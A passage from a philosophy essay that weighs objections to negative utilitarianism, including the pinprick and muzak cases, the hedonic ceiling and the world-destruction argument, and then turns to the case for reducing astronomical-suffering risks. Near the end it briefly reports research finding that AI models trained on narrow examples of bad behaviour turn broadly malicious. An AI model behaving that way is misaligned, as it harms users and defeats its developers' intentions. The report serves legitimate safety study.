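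Someone who accepts the third row may not care what Ord calls it, since she will still put relieving suffering first. But she has given up the claim that morality adds weight of its own, and she has to defend a claim about what is good for people. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, asks separately whether bad things affect a person's well-being more than equal amounts of good things, and whether ill-being matters more morally than an equal amount of positive well-being. Vinding says that a supporter of Weak NU can coherently answer yes to the first question, and cites Eric Mathison's doctoral thesis, *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018). In Knutsson's own example, suffering weighs more both in a person's well-being and morally, but he doesn't say that the two weights must be equal. If they differ, Ord can find a trade that is good for everyone and still forbidden.

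Knutsson's second reply is to deny that anything is good or bad *for* an individual. On this view, there are processes in people's brains and moral claims about which of them we should reduce or promote, but nothing is worse for anyone, so nothing can be worse for everyone. This is a serious drawback for a view that many people hold out of concern for those who suffer. Ord could also restate his complaint without the phrase "worse for", since everyone in his example wants the trade and NU still forbids it. By 2019, Knutsson himself was writing that torture is bad for the person who experiences it.

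Vinding reverses Ord's example by describing people who would refuse 5 units of intense suffering even for 10 units of intense pleasure. Traditional utilitarianism would, in theory, oblige them to accept the trade. This objection applies to a utilitarian who counts units of feeling, but not to one who counts well-being, because a trade that lowers everyone's well-being also lowers the total. Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections to NU have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. Ord's version of the worse-for-everyone argument has no such counterpart.

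Tännsjö uses a similar argument against prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. He imagines a patient whose remaining life would contain 100 more units of happiness than of suffering, but would total −1 once the suffering is given extra weight. For instance, she might have 201 units of happiness and 101 of suffering ahead of her, with the suffering counting double. A prioritarian who weights suffering this way would have to let her die, although her life is worth living. "This cannot be right", Tännsjö writes in *Utilitarianism or Prioritarianism?* (2015).

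Knutsson replies that the weighted sum could also settle whether the patient's life is worth living for her. But many prioritarians don't need this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines the view as applying the extra weight to a person's lifetime well-being, more of which is always better. Saving the patient raises her lifetime total, so this kind of prioritarian saves her. The same reasoning applies to Ord's trade. Ord can therefore prefer prioritarianism to NU without his own main argument counting against him, as long as he means the lifetime version.

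### Muzak, potatoes and a rose thorn

Ord's objections to Absolute and Lexical NU use more extreme examples. In the indifference argument, a utopia full of love, excitement and joy is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, an image he takes from Derek Parfit. Nobody would suffer in either case. Only you can prevent the change, but according to Absolute NU it doesn't matter whether you do.

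Under Lexical NU, you should save the utopia, because happiness can break ties. Ord's pinprick argument therefore adds a tiny pain. One of the inhabitants pricks her thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the scent of the rose already makes up for it. If reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes would have spared her the prick, Lexical NU implies that we should have done it, even though everyone would be far worse off, including the woman we were trying to protect. Ord calls both views "devastatingly callous".

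Knutsson's reply to Ord mentions neither argument. Vinding answers that both rely on our bias towards the status quo. Words like "threat" and "reduced" make us imagine people who miss what they have lost, although by stipulation nobody minds. He asks us to imagine that no world exists yet and to choose between creating a blissful population and creating a perfectly untroubled one. He thinks choosing the untroubled world is then not clearly wrong. In the pinprick case, only the blissful world has a victim, namely the moment of pain.

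Vinding is right that the wording is loaded, but many people see little value in creating happy people and may care less about the choice in his version for that reason. We can avoid this problem by keeping the same people and reversing the change. Suppose the muzak listeners already exist, are perfectly content, and could have the joys of the utopia without making anyone worse off. If you would still give them those joys, your preference does not depend on which world came first, whereas absolute NU implies that neither option is better.

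Vinding's point about the victim is even weaker. The woman with the pricked thumb judges that the rose was worth the pain, and he has to overrule her because of how a single moment of her life felt.

### Is there any positive well-being?

In 2019 Knutsson gave a more radical answer to people who ask why a negative utilitarian ignores positive well-being: "there is no positive well-being, and there will never be any". He thinks we can call a recovery good for someone only in the sense that she would otherwise have been worse off. He reports that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral. Even after major accomplishments, he mainly felt relief, sometimes with excitement about what to do next.

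If happiness never adds anything to a person's well-being, the inhabitants of Ord's utopia would lose nothing when their lives were reduced to muzak and potatoes, provided that nothing troubled them there. The worse-for-everyone argument would also fail. Traditional utilitarianism would then have the same implications as Absolute NU, because only suffering would affect well-being. Ord anticipated this response and called it "a crazy view about what is good for someone". Vinding replies that Epicurean and Buddhist thinkers have long held such views.

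Knutsson (2022) defends part of this answer in a draft paper, *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling*. He argues that no experience feels better than one that is completely free of disturbance. He lists more than a hundred disturbances, from agony and grief to boredom, effort and the feeling that something ought to be better. Critics usually object with counterexamples. Tim O'Keefe, who writes on Epicureanism, imagines being full, warm and hydrated, and then greatly enjoying a chocolate. Knutsson replies that such a person may still be bored, tense or wanting something, and that the chocolate may feel good only because it relieves this.

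The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel put a harder case to Knutsson, without necessarily endorsing it. Two experiences contain the same single disturbance, but one also includes the taste of a dessert. The one with the dessert presumably feels better, and it should still feel better without the disturbance. Knutsson denies that the taste makes the experience better in either case if it relieves nothing. His view requires this answer, but people who enjoy desserts have little reason to agree unless they already accept his view.

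Gunnar Björnsson and Vinding separately raised another objection, which Vinding does not accept. Perhaps we are never completely undisturbed, but when we look for disturbances and find none, we are probably close. If complete undisturbedness is 0, this state is −1, and the best experiences feel 10 units better than this state, then they are at +9, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.

Knutsson offers three replies. The first is that we may not be able to compare the sizes of such differences, but this is awkward for a negative utilitarian, who has to compare amounts of suffering to minimise it. The second is that the disturbances we miss may be large, but this makes introspection less trustworthy, and Knutsson relies on introspection when he says that he finds nothing positive in his own experience. The third is that people who have come close to undisturbedness may find that nothing feels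 better. Here he cites Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher who says that the powerful psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT felt no better than his calmest states. Knutsson claims only that the idea of a ceiling is a "reasonable contender", which is fair, but an opponent of Absolute NU can accept that and still think the idea is probably false.

Even a proof that nothing feels better than being undisturbed would not fully answer Ord. Knutsson says the claim in his draft is about how experiences feel, not about their value. Ord uses "happiness" to stand for whatever might make a life good, and his utopia is full of love as well as pleasure. Someone who thinks love is good for people, apart from how it feels, will still believe that people lose something when only muzak and potatoes are left.

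## Killing, extinction and the priority of preventing astronomical suffering

Most people who want humanity to survive think its survival is good in some way. Ord points out that someone who only wants to minimise suffering cannot give this reason. He repeats R. N. Smart's objection that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even violently, because this would cause little suffering compared with everyday life.

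The objection is strongest against Absolute and Lexical NU, since on these views no future happiness could make up for future suffering. It also applies to Lexical Threshold NU if the future will contain suffering beyond the threshold. It applies to Weak NU only if future suffering, with its extra weight, adds up to more than future happiness.

Knutsson does not deny the implication. He finds it peculiar that Ord relies on this objection when a similar one can be raised against the view Ord favours. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of the "Replacement Argument". According to this argument, a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy new people take their place. If the new people were happier, traditional utilitarianism would require the killing. Knutsson would like to hear Ord's answer, and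 thinks negative utilitarians could use the replies that utilitarians usually give to such objections.

### Five cases and three defences

Knutsson developed this reply in his 2019 paper, where he compares traditional utilitarianism with Absolute NU. He describes five cases in which someone could kill everyone:

| Case | What the killing would achieve | Theory it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | All suffering on Earth ends | Negative |
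| Paradise with Suffering | A near-perfect world avoids some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | There is no future in which suffering exceeds happiness | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Earth | New beings replace us and total well-being rises, perhaps only slightly | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | The same happens to a paradise that had no suffering | Traditional |

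He then asks whether any of three common defences of utilitarianism works better for the traditional theory. The first is that the killing would not be so objectionable. Knutsson thinks this defence works better for negative utilitarians, because killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples include putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to murder others. Killing people to make room for happier ones seems much harder to justify. But his examples make negative utilitarianism look more defensible than it is, because the animal is better off dead and the murderer is a threat, whereas most of the victims in Elimination want to live and threaten nobody.

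A traditional utilitarian might say that her theory at least recommends killing everyone less often than NU does. Knutsson replies that it sometimes recommends this where NU would not. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, and its replacements would have 300 and 200. Happiness minus suffering rises from 40 to 100, so traditional utilitarianism favours the replacement, but NU forbids it because suffering more than triples.

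Knutsson also argues that little would be lost if the present world ended, because sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which one rated 3 and the other −8. Even if Knutsson is right, this does little to favour NU. If suffering will outweigh happiness in the future too, we are in the third case, and traditional utilitarianism also recommends the killing.

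The second defence is that killing everyone is unlikely to be the best act in real life. Utilitarians of both kinds have strong reasons to compromise with people who hold other values. If humans survive, they may one day reduce wild animal suffering, and if all sentient life died out, animals that suffer could evolve again. But surviving humans could also spread suffering beyond Earth. Knutsson thinks killing everyone is about as likely to be optimal under either theory, though he does not try to settle this.

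The third defence is that people bring about the best results by following ordinary moral rules instead of calculating. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory for both theories, because good habits might stop us from killing everyone without making the killing wrong.

Knutsson concludes that none of the defences works better for traditional utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism, so they give no reason to prefer the traditional theory. This is useful against Ord, who is sympathetic to utilitarianism. But someone who thinks it would be wrong to kill everyone whatever the benefits will reject both theories, and the comparison gives her no reason to accept negative utilitarianism.

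Ord could also answer that the two theories differ in outcome, since people still enjoy their lives after a replacement but nobody is left after an elimination. If we object mainly to this loss, and less to the killing, we still have a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson treats this as a separate objection, that NU gives suffering too much weight, and answers in part that there is no positive well-being to lose.

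Vinding adds that we can believe suffering matters more than happiness and also hold other values that forbid destroying the world. This is true, but a view with such a prohibition is no longer purely utilitarian, so Vinding's point defends suffering-focused ethics but not NU.

### Death and health care

Ord makes a similar objection about single deaths. If the average human life is bad on balance, it is good when people die, other things being equal. He says NU implies that the death of one's mother is "astoundingly good", roughly as good as removing all her suffering and letting her live on in constant bliss. Under Absolute NU, the two outcomes are equally good for her, because both remove all her remaining suffering and the bliss counts for nothing. Ord doubts that the family's grief would change this conclusion, since she would die later anyway and they would grieve then.

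Several of Knutsson's complaints are about wording. He says the mother's death would be "less bad" than her living on, not good, and that even from an NU perspective he would call the bad side of his own mother's life only moderately bad. He thinks the example of a mother may bring in misleading thoughts about a lack of love, and that a traditional utilitarian would have to say much the same about a mother who was old, suffering and incurable. These complaints are fair, but Ord could say instead that NU implies a stranger's painless death is less bad than the rest of an ordinary life, and most people would still disagree with that.

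Knutsson also replies that a negative utilitarian can count more than unpleasant feelings as bad for a person. They might think it very bad for people when things they want to avoid happen to them or when their life projects are disrupted. Knutsson imagines a 25-year-old with many plans for reducing suffering. If she dies at 85 rather than 30, fewer things she wants to avoid may happen to her and her projects may be disrupted less, so living longer could be better for her.

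This reply can explain why murder is bad for the victim, but it requires the theory to minimise something broader than suffering. It helps less with the world destruction argument. Future people will also have aversions and unfinished projects, and nearly all of them will die against their will, so a theory that only minimises these harms still implies it would be better if they never existed.

Ord's claim about health care is weaker. He says that, according to NU, the best system is typically the one that saves the fewest lives, so we should copy failed states such as North Korea. Knutsson questions how Ord reached this conclusion, since making Sweden's system more like North Korea's seems a very bad way to reduce suffering. Vinding suggests Belgium and the Netherlands as better models because they offer a wide range of pain relief and allow voluntary euthanasia. Knutsson and Vinding are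 right about North Korea, where bad medicine leaves people in pain. But Ord could have imagined a system that relieved pain very well and never prolonged a life. If only unpleasant feelings count, that system might well be better than the French system under Absolute NU.

### S-risks and the chance of extinction

Knutsson's reply to Ord never mentions s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, but he worked with people who wrote about them. In the reply, he thanks David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who made the case for preventing such suffering three months later, in September 2016, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. The Center was then called the Foundational Research Institute, and Knutsson worked there when he began his paper on world destruction.

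Althaus and Gloor complain that people who discuss humanity's future tend to consider only extinction and utopia. They describe a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, but the unhappy would still outnumber the people alive today by more than a thousand trillion to one. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, some of which lead to wonderful futures and others to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness we think it takes to make up for suffering.

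As an invented example, suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects. Project A makes extinction one percentage point less likely, and if humanity survives, the future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Project B reduces by one point the chance of a disaster that would cause 500 units of suffering. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, the expected values are

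A = 0.01 × (1,000 − 100w) = 10 − w

B = 0.01 × 500w = 5w.

| Weight of suffering | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| about 1.67 | about 8.3 | about 8.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | −10 | 100 |

A traditional utilitarian should choose A. A supporter of Weak NU should choose B if she gives suffering more than about 1.67 times the weight of happiness, but she can still be glad if someone else pays for A. Saving humanity does harm on her view only if that weight is above 10. Under Absolute NU, B is better because it prevents five units of expected suffering, while A adds one.

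Althaus and Gloor accept that if we value extreme happiness and extreme suffering about equally, we should expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and "plausibly quite a bit" more. They reject the million-to-one ratio of happiness to suffering that some effective altruists have suggested to them. The ratio of happiness to suffering determines whether A does harm, but it matters less for the choice between A and B. Even if the future that A saves contained no suffering, A would be worth only 10, and B would still be better if suffering counted more than twice as much as happiness.

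The choice depends more on how much B can reduce the chance of the disaster. If that chance were only one in a thousand, B could reduce it by at most 0.1 percentage points. B would then be worth no more than 0.5w, and would be the better choice only if suffering counted more than about 6.7 times as much as happiness.

Even people who think that A does harm have reasons not to obstruct it. Althaus and Gloor urge those who work on s-risks to cooperate with people trying to ensure humanity's survival and to complement their efforts by "taking care of the things that could go wrong". They argue that other people's values are often legitimate in their own right, and that both groups will do better by working together than by letting people who don't care about the long-term future shape it.

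### Thresholds and tiny probabilities

Lexical Threshold NU gives a more extreme answer. Suppose the 100 units of suffering in the future that A saves include some agony beyond the threshold. The simplest way to apply the view to risks is to minimise the expected amount of such agony first and consider everything else afterwards. Applied this way, the view implies that Project A does harm, even if the future contained a trillion units of happiness.

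Under the same rule, tiny probabilities would decide almost every choice. Suppose the fireworks at a city's festival have a one in a billion chance of leaving someone to die slowly of burns. No number of joyful visitors can make up for that chance, so the city should cancel. If cancelling would put more people on the roads and create a two in a billion chance of an equally terrible death there, the city should go ahead, but only because the risk is lower. Since almost everything we do slightly changes the chance that someone will be in agony, happiness would hardly ever affect what we should do.

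A defender who ignores every risk below one in a million could end up accepting ten thousand separate risks just below that level, which together amount to nearly a 1 per cent chance of agony.

A ceiling on the value of happiness avoids this problem. With Knutsson's ceiling of 1 million units, a one in a million chance of suffering with a disvalue of 2 million has an expected disvalue of 2 units. A little happiness can outweigh that, at least in a world that is not already close to the ceiling. If the chance is one half or more, no amount of happiness is enough. This treats small risks much more sensibly, though the value of a festival would still depend on how much happiness there is on distant planets.

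### S-risks without negative utilitarianism

The main organisations that work on s-risks do not ask their supporters to accept NU. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *About us* page that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". Because of the word "easily", this claim is compatible with Weak NU and with many views that are not utilitarian. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its work as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI in order to reduce s-risks. The Center studies how AI models develop malicious personas, and how AI systems could bargain in ways that make conflicts between them less destructive. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) considers a wider range of possible sources of s-risks, including lasting authoritarian rule, the exploitation of sentient artificial beings and the spread of factory farming into space.

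Even someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight may have reason to fund project B. In the example, A was worth 9 and B was worth 5, so B is the better buy if it costs less than five-ninths as much as A. Althaus and Gloor expect good opportunities to remain because so few people have looked for them. The field is still small, and the Center for Reducing Suffering has usually spent about $125,000 a year. Althaus and Gloor also think avoiding the worst futures may be easier than creating a utopia, which requires a great many things to go right.

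DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, adds an argument from moral uncertainty. Moral views differ on what makes a future good, but most imply that we should prevent severe suffering. Suppose a donor is 80 per cent confident that happiness and suffering count equally, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that suffering counts ten times as much. If she averages the values in the table using these probabilities, A is worth 7.2 and B is worth 14. This calculation should not persuade her by itself, because it assumes that a unit of value means the same under both views and so gives most influence to the view with the larger numbers. Althaus and Gloor prefer to imagine a parliament in which different moral views have votes. Suffering reduction would get many votes, but other causes would get some too.

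DiGiovanni also explains why s-risks might not deserve priority. The worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. We have little direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. It is also hard to predict how our actions will affect the distant future, so attempts to help could backfire. DiGiovanni suggests concentrating on choices in the near future that could lock in lasting conditions, such as the goals of powerful AI systems. This requires fewer predictions, but we still have to know which of those conditions would lead to more suffering.

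Some of the work may also be less neglected than it looks. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to research showing that AI models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can behave maliciously more generally. The Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on this research. That is good news for people worried about s-risks, but it weakens the argument that donors can achieve unusually much because nobody else is interested.

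Another argument for giving priority to preventing extinction is that humanity can change its mind only if it survives. If we are wrong about suffering, our descendants may find out and act accordingly. DiGiovanni replies that s-risks could remove this option too, because they tend to occur in futures where typical human values have lost control. Civilisations that had spread across space before agreeing on their values might also be too far apart to coordinate. This is a good reply to the assumption that survival keeps every option open, but extinction removes the option for certain, while people could still correct their mistakes in some of the futures where we survive.
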